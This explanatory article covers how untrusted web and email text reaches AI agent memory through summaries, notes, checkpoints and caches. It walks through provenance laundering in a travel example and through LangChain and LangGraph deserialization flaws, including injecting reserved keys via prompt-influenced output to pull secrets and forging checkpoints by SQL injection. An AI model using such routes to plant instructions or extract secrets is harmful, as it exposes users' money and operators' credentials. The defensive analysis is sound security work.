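# How Untrusted Data Enters AI Agent Memory Through Serialization, Conversion and Summarization

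## How data leaves an AI agent and comes back

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools in a loop. The tools are software functions that do things like fetch a web page, edit a file or send an email. After each call, the program adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses the next action. People use agents to plan trips, answer customers and write software, and a single task can run for hours.

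Much of the text an AI agent processes comes from strangers. Web pages, emails and shared documents reach the model through the same input as the user's own requests, and the software around the model saves part of this text for later. Before the agent loads it again, programs convert it to other formats, shorten it and file it under new headings. After these changes, a sentence from an unknown website can look like a note about the user. Software security, where unsafe stored data is a decades-old problem, and newer research on prompt injection both study how this happens. In prompt injection, an outsider's text gets a language model to follow instructions that the outsider had no right to give.

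### Sessions and context

A language model's weights, the numbers produced by training, stay the same from one request to the next. Everything else the model works from is in its context, the text it receives at one step, including instructions, conversation, tool results and any loaded memory.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, describes an interface that is stateless by default. To continue a conversation, a program resends the whole history with the new message at the end. A beta feature keeps the conversation on Anthropic's side, but only until five minutes after the last request. The calling program therefore supplies the conversation history the model receives, which can include replies the programmer wrote by hand in place of the model's own.

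A session is one bounded run of an agent. When it ends, the program discards the conversation and only stored state remains. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, write the context at step $t$ of session $s$ as

$$C_{s,t} = A(I, H_{s,t}, p_{s,t}, q_{s,t})$$

Here $I$ stands for the instructions of the system and its developer, $H$ for the history of the current session, $q$ for the current input, and $p$ for the part of the stored state that the program loads at this step. $A$ is the procedure that assembles them. $p$ may be a small fraction of everything in storage, and a stored file affects a model only when some program copies it into a context. Some programs load a given file every time, while others load it only if a search finds it or the agent opens it.

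### Kinds of agent memory

Agent memory is any stored state that outlives a session and can return to the context. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, divide its life into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation turns tool results, plans and feedback into candidate memories. Evolution merges the candidates into the existing store, settles conflicts and drops what seems useless, and retrieval picks out what bears on the current task. Their definition leaves the storage format open, and in practice it varies a good deal:

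- Saved notes are short texts that an agent writes for later sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps an index of its notes and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first, into every conversation. The longer notes sit in separate files that the agent opens when it needs them.
- Session summaries condense a long conversation. Agents need them even in the middle of a task, because a context has a maximum size. Developers of coding agents call this step compaction.
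- Files in the agent's working folder can hold anything, including standing instructions that people have written for it.
- Searchable stores hold many entries, of which the agent retrieves a few at a time. A common type is the vector database, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
- Checkpoints are saved snapshots of an agent's state from which a run can resume. LangGraph, a framework for building agents from the company LangChain, saves one at every step. A run with two steps leaves four: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each step.
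- Caches keep a copy of a result so that the program need not fetch or compute it again.

One application often uses several of these. LangChain recommends checkpoints for continuing a single conversation and a separate store for facts and preferences that should carry over between conversations. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), another survey, points out that forms of memory differ in how easily people can inspect or correct them. Claude Code's notes are plain text that the user can open and edit, while few users could open and edit a checkpoint in a database.

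### What software does to stored data

Serialization turns a running program's state into bytes or text that software can store or send. A chess player who writes down the position of every piece so they can finish the game the next day is serializing the board. Deserialization rebuilds the state from that record. If the player forgot to write down whose turn it was, the rebuilt board will look complete, but the game may still go wrong.

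Parsing works out the structure of a text by fixed rules. Different rules can give different results for the same text. A reader in London parses 03/04 as the third of April and a reader in New York parses it as the fourth of March, and both are correct by local convention. Parsing can also fail. In Claude Code, for example, a rule file can begin with a header that limits the rule to certain files. If an error, even a typo, prevents the header from parsing, the program ignores the header and loads the rule without that limit.

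Normalization rewrites different encodings of the same content into one standard form. An address book that changes every "St." to "Street" will catch duplicates it used to miss, but it will also change "St. Mary's Church" to "Street Mary's Church". Single letters can also need normalizing. For example, é can be stored as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on a screen.

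Consolidation uses a language model to condense what an agent has processed into a shorter stored memory. Like the minutes of a meeting, the result can omit who made a claim and how certain they were. For example, "the supplier's salesman expects prices to fall" can become "prices will fall". Programmers can't test consolidation against written rules, as they can a parser, because the model generates new wording each time.

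### Instructions inside data

In direct prompt injection, an attacker types instructions to the model as its user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in outside content, such as a web page or an email, that the model processes for someone else. Xie and colleagues point out that either kind can persist after the session in which it arrived. They compare this to stored cross-site scripting, a flaw in which a website saves text from one visitor and other visitors' browsers later run it as code.

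Conventional software defends well against this kind of confusion by keeping code and data apart, but most language model applications lack this defence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces indirect injection to commands and untrusted documents sharing one context, both in natural language. Developers put markers around outside text and label it with a role, such as "user" or "tool". According to the survey, these practices are useful but do not create a hard boundary.

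*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some evidence about why the labels fail. Ye and colleagues built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the classifiers on identical web text under different role labels, so that only the labels could make a difference. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 percent and that of "tool" never above 20, so how the text sounded outweighed its label. The four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. They accept that leading models generally catch older attack patterns, but they attribute this to memorization, which does not help against an attack in new wording.

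A loaded memory joins the same stream of text as everything else the model reads. Anthropic states in Claude Code's documentation that the agent treats instruction files and notes as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance. It advises users who want to be certain an action is blocked to use a hook, a small program that runs regardless of what the model decides.

### Content, provenance and authority

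The sentence "Buy the flexible fare" is an order when it comes from the user, advice when it appears on a travel blog, and may be a binding rule when it appears in an employer's travel policy. Its content, meaning what the words say, is the same each time, but its provenance and authority differ. Provenance is the record of where the text came from and how software transformed it. Authority is what the text may justify.

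Being right does not give someone authority, though people often confuse the two. The blogger may be right about train fares and still have no say over anyone's credit card. The user is entitled to decide how to spend the money, even if they are wrong about the fares.

Provenance is also separate from authority. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an agent's decision from the evidence that supports it. A false memory can cause an action without providing evidence for it. Even a perfect log of causes therefore doesn't show whether the agent had good grounds to act, and someone still has to decide which sources may justify which actions.

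A transformation causes problems when it keeps the content but drops the source. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this provenance laundering. A model rewrites an outside observation as apparent user history, and the new version seems to have more authority than the old. They propose that a summary may preserve information but must never raise the authority of its source. They also want authority to depend on records that the platform keeps separately from the memory's text. The phrase "user-confirmed" in a note doesn't show that the user confirmed anything, because anyone could have written it.

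### A travel page, one week later

Laundering can happen without an attacker. Suppose a blogger writes a harmless post about a weekend in Porto and recommends the flexible train fare because plans change. A badge at the top marks the post as sponsored, and a reader complains in the comments about the 9:15 train. A user planning a trip asks an agent for help, and the agent finds the post.

First, software fetches the page's HTML, the code from which a browser draws it. With the tool described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the result includes the page's address, title and time of retrieval, so provenance is clearer here than it will be later. But content may already be missing or out of date, because the tool does not support pages that a browser assembles by running scripts and may return an older copy from its cache. A list of permitted domains can limit what the tool fetches, though Anthropic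 warns that a lookalike letter from another alphabet can let a different domain through. Even when the list works, it checks only the address, so it cannot distinguish the reader's comment from the post on the same permitted domain.

The tool then converts the page to text, which removes the layout and images. In this case, it also removes the sponsored badge and the visible division between the blogger's words and the reader's. If the page is long, the tool may cut off the end. Claude Code's own fetch tool, which Anthropic calls "lossy by design", converts the HTML and has a small model answer a question from the converted text. The main model usually receives only that answer, according to Anthropic's reference page as quoted by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services.

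Software could scan the page for hidden instructions at this point, but a filter that scans the HTML checks a different text from the one the model receives. Claude Code's handling of instruction files is a smaller example of this mismatch. It strips certain comments when it loads such a file automatically, but the comments remain when the agent opens the same file with its reading tool.

The text now enters the conversation, and the model drafts an itinerary. Among the museum hours it writes, in its own words, "The flexible fare is worth having." The user replies that it all sounds good. The link between that sentence and the blog is lost unless software preserves it. Anthropic's tool can do this with citations that record where the quoted passage appears in the source, but they are optional for fetched pages. The program could also ask the user to confirm the specific fare before any purchase,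 because approval of a whole itinerary is weak evidence of consent to each item in it.

Then the conversation grows too long, and a model summarizes it: "Planning a trip to Porto. Prefers flexible fares." The summary omits the blog and the blogger's reason, and it presents a suggestion the user accepted without much thought as a preference. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that this loss is hard to intercept. A memory manager chooses what to store, so a check can be added at that point, but a summarizer must process the entire context and blurs the distinctions between sources as it does so. Every long session goes through this step, even if the agent has no memory feature. A program can compare each claim in the summary with the original text while it still has both. Some systems also attach a taint label, which marks data as derived from an untrusted source.

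Before the session ends, the program serializes the summary, or the agent copies the useful part into a note. The wording may stay the same, but its context changes because "prefers flexible fares" is now in a file of facts about the user. Claude Code records each note's type and when it was written. One type covers the user's role and working preferences. Neither field identifies the web page a claim came from, and the rest of the conversation, which would have explained the line, may be gone. Software can restrict who writes to the file, and a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, can reveal later changes. Both checks would pass here because the agent itself wrote the mistake into the file, and the file hasn't changed since.

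A week later the user asks for a train ticket to Lisbon. The program starts a new session and gives the model the note along with the request. The agent buys the more expensive ticket and can cite a stored preference as the reason. This costs the user only a few euros, but someone could deliberately plant text by the same route to trigger a sensitive action, which is a tool call with consequences, such as paying, sending, deleting or running code. Xie and colleagues tested five models with planted content and found that it had its intended effect in about 42 percent of cases.

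Just before the purchase, software could also check what supports the choice of fare and whether that source may justify spending money. By then, the only support on file is a line about the user's preferences. The earlier checks don't cover this line, because the domain list approved an address and the checksum verified some bytes. The same problem arises wherever an agent stores and reloads what it has read, because each transformation can change which checked properties still hold.

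## Stored data read back as program objects

A stored record can cause harm before any language model reads it. A program that loads the record may rebuild objects from it, which combine data with methods, the functions that work on that data. A calendar event, for example, might hold a date and have a method that sends a reminder. An object's methods come from its class, the template for objects of its kind. Rebuilding an object often runs some of its class's code, so a person who can write the record may be able to influence which code runs.

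Security researchers call this weakness unsafe deserialization. MITRE's *CWE-502*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as deserializing untrusted data without doing enough to ensure that the result is valid. The entry dates from 2006, and the catalogue's annual list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses included it every year from 2019 to 2025. In December 2025, the same weakness was disclosed in the core of LangChain, a framework many developers use to build agents.

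### What different formats can store

A program that loads plain JSON, a text format, gets back only simple data such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries (sets of named values). SafeTensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, holds only a model's numerical weights. A parser for a data-only format can have bugs, but a record in such a format has no way to name a class or a function.

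A customer and a supplier who both have a name and an address look the same in JSON, so a program that treats them differently has to record which is which. Some formats do this with type tags, which give the class of each object. When the program loads a record, it looks up the class and builds an object from the stored values. An attacker who can edit the record can choose among the classes the program already has and set the values that go into them, but can't add new code this way.

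*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file in Python's built-in pickle format as a sequence of small instructions that a simple virtual machine inside Python executes in order. Some instructions create a number or a string, while others import a function by name and call it. Pickle allows these calls so that programmers can specify a function to do any work an object needs when it is loaded, such as reading a model's weights from a separate file. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so a file can also call one that runs operating system commands. Python's documentation warns users never to unpickle untrusted data, as *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) notes.

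| Kind of format | What a record can specify | What can run during loading |
|---|---|---|
| Data only (plain JSON, SafeTensors) | Values | The parser |
| Type tags (JSON with class names) | Values, and the class of each object | Methods of the named classes |
| Instructions (pickle) | Values, classes and function calls | Any Python function the record names |

### Why checking the loaded object comes too late

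A programmer might load a record and then check that the result is the expected kind of object. This is fine with plain JSON, but with type tags or pickle, loading the record can create harmful objects or run code before the check happens.

Slides on the website of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, list the steps Java follows to read an object. In step 4, the program finds the classes named in the data. In step 6, it restores the object's fields, the named values inside it, and may run a class's own loading method. Optional validation follows in step 8. The program casts the object, which means confirming that it has the expected type, only in step 9. An object of the wrong class can therefore do damage in step 6, before the cast fails with an error.

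Throwing the object away may not help either, because some classes have a clean-up method that runs when the program disposes of an object. Thomas points out in *It's a PHP unserialization vulnerability Jim, but not as we know it* that PHP, a language for building websites, runs certain methods automatically both when a program loads an object and when it destroys one.

In a Python example from MITRE, a program receives a login token, unpickles it, and then verifies a cryptographic signature to confirm that the token is genuine. The signature is inside the pickled data, so the program has to unpickle the token before it can check whether the token is safe to unpickle.

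### Gadget chains and the classic cases

An attacker who can choose classes but can't supply code must use the code already in the program. Researchers call a usable piece of that code a gadget. Several gadgets that trigger one another form a gadget chain, and none of the classes involved needs to have a bug. Suppose a class for temporary files has a clean-up method that calls "close" on whatever object is in one of its fields. That object is normally a file, but the stored record determines what goes in the field, so the attacker can substitute an object from another class whose "close" method does something more serious. That object may in turn call a method on an object in one of its own fields, and so on, until the chain reaches code that can write files or start programs.

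Esser (2010), in *Utilizing Code Reuse/ROP in PHP Application Exploits*, described this technique for PHP and called it property-oriented programming ("property" is PHP's term for a field). An attacker can enter a method only at its start, and needs a way to create objects and set all their properties. PHP's unserialize() function provides that, and many websites called it on data from visitors. One case in MITRE's entry is a content management system that could run an attacker's code after loading a cookie, a small record that a site keeps in the visitor's browser. Sites write their own cookies, so it's easy to forget that visitors can change them before sending them back.

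The 2013 flaw in Ruby on Rails, another web framework, affected developers who had never chosen a risky format. Rails automatically converted strings in a visitor's request into other data types. Patterson's *Multiple vulnerabilities in parameter parsing in Action Pack* (2013) explained that one of these conversions parsed the string as YAML, a text format that in Ruby could also describe objects. An application that accepted XML requests therefore also accepted YAML inside the XML. Every version of Rails had the flaw. CERT/CC's *Ruby on Rails Action Pack framework insecurely typecasts YAML* (2013) gave it the maximum base score of 10 and noted that exploit code was already public. Developers who couldn't upgrade had to remove the YAML conversion or turn off XML. There was no fix for applications that had deliberately enabled YAML requests, so Patterson advised their developers to disable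 them.

In Java, the unsafe practice was common long before anyone had a good way to exploit it. Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh write in *Friday the 13th JSON Attacks* (HPE, 2017) that the attack had been known since 2011 but got little attention because nobody knew of classes in popular libraries that would lead to running code. In 2015, Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence published a gadget in Apache Commons Collections, a library that many applications included. Attackers could then take over applications that had not changed. Frohoff and Lawrence also offer a collection of gadget chains from common Java libraries on the web page for their talk. A chain works only if the application deserializes data unsafely and has the required classes available. The application doesn't have to use those classes, so adding a library can make an old flaw exploitable.

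Several experts, including Muñoz and Mirosh, responded by recommending that developers switch to secure JSON libraries. Their 2017 paper partly tests that advice. Simple JSON did well, but Java and .NET developers wanted to send objects, and many libraries add class names to support this. Of the ten libraries in the paper's summary, six included type names by default and the other four could be configured to do so. Five of the ten controlled types only by casting the object after loading it. One library was vulnerable even though it avoided the methods that normally fill in an object's fields, because its error handler called a method on the half-built object. Muñoz and Mirosh concluded that the format itself is irrelevant. The risk depends on whether a library runs methods on types that the data selects, and whether enough classes are available to build a chain.

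### When user data looks like a marker

LangChain also stores objects as JSON with type tags, and its flaw involved those tags. Such tags can cause problems even without an attacker.

Suppose a farm shop has a program that saves its records as JSON. JSON has no type for calendar dates, so the programmer reserves the key "kind" to mark the program's own objects:

```
{"kind": "date", "value": "2026-05-04"}
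```

Whenever the loader finds a dictionary with that key, it builds the matching object. The program also lets staff save notes with any keys they like, and someone describes a new fruit:

```
{"kind": "date", "value": "Medjool"}
```

The program saves this without an error. The next morning it tries to find Medjool in the calendar and crashes. A better loader wouldn't fix this, because the two records have the same structure and nothing in the file shows which one the program made. Only the code that writes the file has that information.

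The writing code therefore has to escape the note, which means marking it so that the loader will not interpret it. One way is to wrap every ordinary dictionary that contains "kind" in a second reserved key:

```
{"escaped": {"kind": "date", "value": "Medjool"}}
```

The loader removes the wrapper and returns the contents as plain data. The calendar date has no wrapper, so it still becomes a date.

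The key "escaped" is now reserved too. If some animals get out and a member of staff saves `{"escaped": {"goats": 3}}`, the loader will treat the outer dictionary as a wrapper and return only `{"goats": 3}`, which no longer shows that the goats are missing. To prevent this, the writing code must also wrap any dictionary whose only key is "escaped". The loader then removes only the added layer and returns the original record.

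LangChain now follows both rules. Its marker is "lc", and the patched code in Supermodel Tools' copy of *_validation.py* wraps any ordinary dictionary that contains "lc" or looks like an escape wrapper. This problem is easier to solve than fake conversation tags, where text imitates the markers that separate speakers and a model, rather than a parser, has to distinguish the real markers from the fake ones.

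### LangGrinch

Before the patch, LangChain had no such escaping. The functions that write its format, dumps() and dumpd(), saved an ordinary dictionary with an "lc" key unchanged, so the functions that read it, load() and loads(), treated the dictionary as one of LangChain's own objects. Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported the flaw, which became known as LangGrinch, on 4 December 2025. Its official record, the CVE Program's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), lists it as CVE-2025-68664, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. In a post for Cyata (2025), Porat writes that it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years. The fault was a few missing lines in the code that writes the format, though Porat had been auditing the loading code, where one would expect a deserialization flaw.

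An attacker could plant the reserved key through prompt injection, without getting a file onto anyone's server. Besides its text, a LangChain message has an `additional_kwargs` field for extra data that came with a model's reply and a `response_metadata` field for details about the reply. Prompt injection can influence both, according to OSV's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a public vulnerability database. It describes these fields as the most common route and also mentions the more general `metadata` field. A model that had read a hostile web page could therefore produce structured data containing the reserved key, and LangChain would save that data and load it again during normal use.

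The advisory lists twelve affected uses. Some call the loading functions directly, but others are features that a developer could use without realizing that they serialize anything. These features include message history, caches of model output, a simple vector store and an older way of streaming events while an agent runs. The first three are forms of agent memory and are among the places where an agent is most likely to store text from outside.

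There were limits on what injected data could do. LangChain built only classes from packages it trusted, so this was never as open as pickle. The advisory names three such packages, and Porat found that the permitted classes also came from packages that connect to services such as Amazon's. What an attacker could gain depended on the settings and on what the application did next:

| What injected data could do | Condition before the patch | Default after the patch |
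|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a password or key from the server's environment | `secrets_from_env` was on, which was the default | The setting is off |
| Build a LangChain object with values the attacker chose | The class was on the permitted list | The list covers only classes from LangChain's core package |
| Run code through a template | A later step rendered the template | The loader blocks templates of this type |

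The environment is a set of named values that the operating system passes to a program, and servers often keep passwords and access keys there. LangChain's format includes a special object that stands for a secret, which the loader replaces with the real value. Injected data containing this object could make the loader insert any value from the environment. If the application then put the result into the message history, an attacker taking part in the conversation might be able to read it. Porat also found an attack that worked without seeing any output. One of the permitted classes sent a request to a network address as soon as the loader created an object of that class, and the injected data could control both the address and the secret sent with the request.

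Accounts differ on whether the flaw allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* states that it did. Porat, who found the flaw, reports that a permitted class could hold a template in Jinja2, a language for filling in text that can also run Python code, but that loading the template did not run it unless a later step rendered it. Porat suspected that a direct route existed but had not found one. Porat's account is more specific than Red Hat's short statement, so it seems best to say that code execution was possible under certain conditions. Red Hat also lists two severity scores, 9.3 from itself and the CVE record and 8.2 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The underlying ratings differ only in whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component.

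LangChain fixed the Python framework in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. The patch added the missing escaping, which should stop ordinary data from becoming an object, and the stricter defaults in the table limit the damage if some still does. The JavaScript version had the same flaw, and OSV lists it and its fixes separately in *CVE-2025-68665*.

### Was LangGrinch just an ordinary bug?

There is a good case that the LangChain flaw was an ordinary programming bug. Forgetting to escape reserved markers is an old mistake, and LangChain released a fix within three weeks of Porat's report. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment the day after the CVE record appeared, listing a proof of concept but no active exploitation. On this view, it matters little that the data passed through a language model, and anyone who has installed the update has no further reason to worry.

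Porat attributes the mistake to treating model output as internal data. Web developers have mostly learned to distrust what visitors send, but data that a program has saved itself seems safer. The advisory warns that applications were vulnerable if they trusted their own serialized output. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Porat as saying that agent frameworks often save, stream and later rebuild structured data that a prompt has influenced. A model's reply may look internal because it comes from a service that the developer chose and pays for, but if the model has just read a stranger's email, part of the reply may in effect come from the stranger.

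It's hard to prove what LangChain's developers assumed, since a simple oversight would have left the same gap in the code. The old defaults are better evidence, because a loader that fills in passwords from the server's environment by default makes sense only if its designers expected to load their own data. LangChain also seems to have considered the report unusual, since it paid a $4,000 bounty when its earlier awards had not exceeded $125.

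The objection's claim that the problem is "now fixed" was true only until May 2026. OSV's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026) describes a further flaw, CVE-2026-44843, with a severity of 8.2. Some older features still loaded data with the broadest list of permitted classes, and an error in the check for secrets let some injected data avoid the escaping that LangChain had added in December. An attacker could realistically use the flaw to poison a chat history. The injected data could load as a message object, such as a system message, which normally carries the developer's instructions, and LangChain would store it for later turns. Versions 1.3.3 and 0.3.85 fix the flaw. LangChain also deprecated the older features and advises developers to stop using them.

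This second flaw only partly supports Porat. An application was exposed only if it accepted structured data from a user or a network request, passed it to LangChain without reducing it to a fixed form, preserved its nested structure and used one of the older features. The attack could therefore begin with an ordinary request, as in the Rails case, without any model output. An application that accepted only plain text from users was unlikely to be at risk. Still, the flaw is evidence that adding one missing escape had not fully controlled which data could become an object.

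LangChain's guidance is now close to Porat's position. Its reference page for these functions, *load*, tells developers to treat a serialized record as "executable configuration rather than plain text". The page also calls the default list of permitted classes unsafe for untrusted data, but one of its code examples labels that default "recommended", and a developer in a hurry will probably copy the example.

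The bug was ordinary, but the assumption behind it is likely to cause others. Anyone building a framework that saves model output in a format with type tags has to decide whether to treat that output as data or as part of the program, and updating LangChain does not protect other frameworks. LangGraph has had related flaws in how it restores checkpoints.

### Comparing the defences

Data-only formats are the strongest defence against this weakness, because the loader has no objects to build. They are less convenient, though, and people have been slow to switch. Hugging Face released one such format, SafeTensors, in September 2022. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9 percent still contained a pickle file. Repositories with only pickle files accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month. Even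 when people convert a model, they often leave the old pickle next to the new file. The switch should be easier for agent memory, much of which is text anyway. But a data-only format protects only the program that loads the record, and a note in plain JSON can still contain a sentence that a model later treats as an instruction.

A program that does need objects can keep a list of permitted types and refuse everything else. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, has used such a list by default since November 2024. Kellas and colleagues tested it on a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 15.4 percent of them had at least one model that needed something not on the list. A list that blocks too much may lead developers to switch the protection off, as the maintainers of one affected library did so that its models would load.

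*PickleBall*, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, tries to avoid this by analyzing each library's source code to determine which classes and functions its models need. It loaded 79.8 percent of 252 harmless models, considerably more than the best existing loader did, and stopped all 84 malicious ones, some of which were synthetic. Writing such restrictions by hand is error-prone. Applegate and Kellas cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found insecure custom loaders in 25 percent of the projects they studied.

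A permitted type can also be dangerous. MITRE warns that a list of permitted types is not enough on its own, because researchers keep discovering new gadgets. LangChain states that its list does not restrict what a permitted class does while the loader builds it. For untrusted data, it recommends allowing only chat messages, which run no risky code when they load. This prevents attacks on the program, but would still let through a forged chat message that appears to be the model's own earlier reply.

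Many platforms also scan pickle files for known dangerous functions before anyone loads them. This works only if the scanner and the loader interpret the file the same way, and pickle has no official specification to ensure they do. Applegate and Kellas generated random pickle files and ran them through the three implementations that come with Python. They found 14 discrepancies, four of which could let a malicious file past a scanner.

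Signatures let a program detect tampering. A signature works like a checksum that only someone with a secret key can produce, and the program checks it before loading the record. This would have prevented the attack on the PHP site that loaded altered cookies. A valid signature shows that the record came from someone with the key, but like the checksum on the Porto note, it doesn't show that the contents are safe. In LangGrinch, the vulnerable application saved the injected data itself, so it would have signed that data too.

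## Restoring an agent from checkpoints and caches

Checkpoints make an application more likely to store hostile data itself, as in LangGrinch, because an agent that saves its state after every step also saves whatever it has just read.

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop, and a large refund has to wait until Monday for a manager's approval. The framework saves a checkpoint and stops the program, so that it doesn't have to run all weekend and a crash won't lose its work. On Monday, the framework rebuilds the agent's working state from the checkpoint, a step called rehydration.

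### From a saved step to a running agent

LangGraph's checkpointer saves and loads the state. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes how the checkpointer stores checkpoints in SQLite, a database that fits in a single file. Each row has identifiers for the conversation, the checkpoint and the checkpoint before it. The row also contains the serialized state, a label for its format, and details such as the user's name and the step number.

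To resume a run, the framework does roughly the following:

1. It asks the database for a checkpoint from the conversation. This is usually the latest one, but it can be an earlier one if the user wants to rewind.
2. It reads the format label and chooses the matching decoder.
3. The decoder rebuilds the messages and other objects.
4. The agent continues from the next step.

None of these steps checks who produced the row. This is easy to overlook because the same people usually write the loader and the saving code, and they test the loader with records their own code saved, which are all harmless. The loader also has to restore dates, messages and developer-defined objects, so a very strict one would break features people want.

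The assumption that only the program writes to its store is often true, but the program also stores text that other people wrote. The refund agent's checkpoint contains the customer's email next to a field that records whether the manager has approved the refund.

Someone who could edit this checkpoint could change the approval field from "waiting" to "approved" without running any code. Even a loader for a data-only format would accept the change, because "approved" is a valid value. A checkpoint that nobody has edited can also be wrong by Monday, because the customer may have received the money some other way or the manager may have changed jobs. Similarly, rewinding can bring back a permission that someone has since withdrawn. It is safer for a program to look up permissions again when it resumes than to restore them from the checkpoint.

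The published LangGraph flaws had a more drastic result, because a bad record could run code on the server.

### A malformed character and a weaker format

LangGraph's default serializer first tries to save a checkpoint as msgpack, a compact binary format similar to JSON. In older versions, it switched to a JSON mode if msgpack failed on malformed text. OSV's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) lists illegal "surrogate" values as the trigger and rates the severity 7.4. Surrogates are numbers that Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, reserves for use in pairs. An unpaired surrogate doesn't represent any character, and strict software rejects it. Unpaired surrogates can occur by accident, for example when a program cuts off a text in the middle of an emoji.

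The fallback was presumably there so that one bad character wouldn't stop an agent in the middle of a task. But the JSON mode could rebuild custom objects, which it marked with "lc", the same reserved key as in LangGrinch, and a record in that mode could make the loader call any Python function. The flaw became public a month before Porat reported LangGrinch. It was more serious than LangGrinch in one respect, because LangGraph had no list of permitted classes at the time.

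Docker's *CVE-2025-64439*, which reproduces the full advisory, says an application was at risk only if it saved untrusted data in checkpoints and used the default serializer. An attacker needed the state to include malformed text, to trigger the fallback, and data that imitated a saved object. In the advisory's demonstration, these are in separate fields. Both could arrive as ordinary content, so the attacker didn't need access to the database. Many agents would have met the conditions by reading web pages and saving the results.

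LangChain fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0 of the package `langgraph-checkpoint`. The new version has a list of permitted classes and deprecates saving in the JSON mode. Developers didn't have to change their code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) adds that deployments that use the separate package `langgraph-api` are safe from version 0.5 onward.

### Pickle in the cache

LangGraph can also cache the result of a step and reuse it when the input is the same. The cache used the same serializer as checkpoints. According to OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026), if msgpack couldn't handle a value, the cache could store it as pickle, the format whose records can call functions, and unpickle it later. This fallback was on by default for the cache, although Porat notes that it was off by default for checkpoints.

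This flaw, CVE-2026-27794, has a severity of 6.6 in the advisory and was harder to exploit than the previous one. LangGraph doesn't cache steps by default, so a developer had to turn on the cache and select at least one step to store in it. The attacker also needed write access to the cache's storage. According to the advisory, an attacker could get this access if, for example, the cache was in Redis, a data store that programs reach over a network, with a weak password or none, if other services or customers shared the cache, or if a SQLite file had loose permissions. Version 4.0.0 of `langgraph-checkpoint` fixes the flaw by turning off the pickle fallback by default.

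Researchers at the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability programme run by the security company Trend Micro, found the flaw, but their account differs from the advisory's. Zero Day Initiative's *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) gives a severity of 8.1 and states that an attacker needs no authentication. The two severity ratings differ only in the privileges an attacker needs, which are "high" in the advisory and "none" on the Zero Day Initiative page. The ratings may be based on different installations. An attacker can write to an open Redis server without logging in, but would need an account to change a file on a well-run server. The advisory is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether an application was exposed, because the Zero Day Initiative page doesn't mention that the attacker has to write to the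 cache.

### A checkpoint that was never in the database

In June 2026, Porat published an attack that combined two flaws. The first, CVE-2025-67644, was in the code that searches for old checkpoints. LangGraph's `get_state_history()` function retrieves a conversation's earlier checkpoints, and the caller can filter them by names and values, such as "step" and 3. The SQLite checkpointer turned this filter into an SQL query, which is a text command to the database. It sent the values separately, which is the standard way to prevent a database from interpreting them as instructions, but it pasted the names directly into the query. Anyone who could choose the names could therefore change what the query did, a flaw known as SQL injection.

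Porat used the injection to make the database return a row that had never been in the table. The checkpointer treated this row as a saved checkpoint and passed its contents to the msgpack decoder, which had the second flaw, CVE-2026-28277. Plain msgpack holds only data, but developers can add their own types. LangGraph had added a type that named a Python function and a value to call it with, which made its version of msgpack about as dangerous as pickle. Decoding the forged checkpoint could therefore run any command on the server.

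The attacker never wrote to the store, so strict file permissions wouldn't have helped, and an administrator who searched the table for altered rows would have found none. A signature on each checkpoint could have exposed the forgery before the decoder ran.

The Hacker News (2026) rates the severity of the query flaw at 7.3 and the decoder flaw at 6.8. Together, the flaws gave an attacker control of the server, although neither score suggests an emergency. According to Check Point, that control would extend to the agent's access keys, its past conversations and any customer data it had handled.

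The attack worked only if developers ran LangGraph on their own servers with the SQLite or Redis checkpointer and the application let users control the filter. LangChain's managed service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable. Porat demonstrates the full attack only for SQLite, but reports a similar query flaw in the Redis checkpointer, CVE-2026-27022, with the same preconditions. Check Point adds that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in login, so developers have to put one in front of it.

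The number of exposed applications is unclear. Porat reports more than 50 million LangGraph downloads a month, but one developer can account for many downloads, and many applications have no reason to let users search old checkpoints with their own filters.

Porat's team also found places where the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers pasted numbers into queries. Python doesn't enforce the types that programmers declare, so a setting meant for a number could also accept text, which can contain a command. LangChain changed these queries too.

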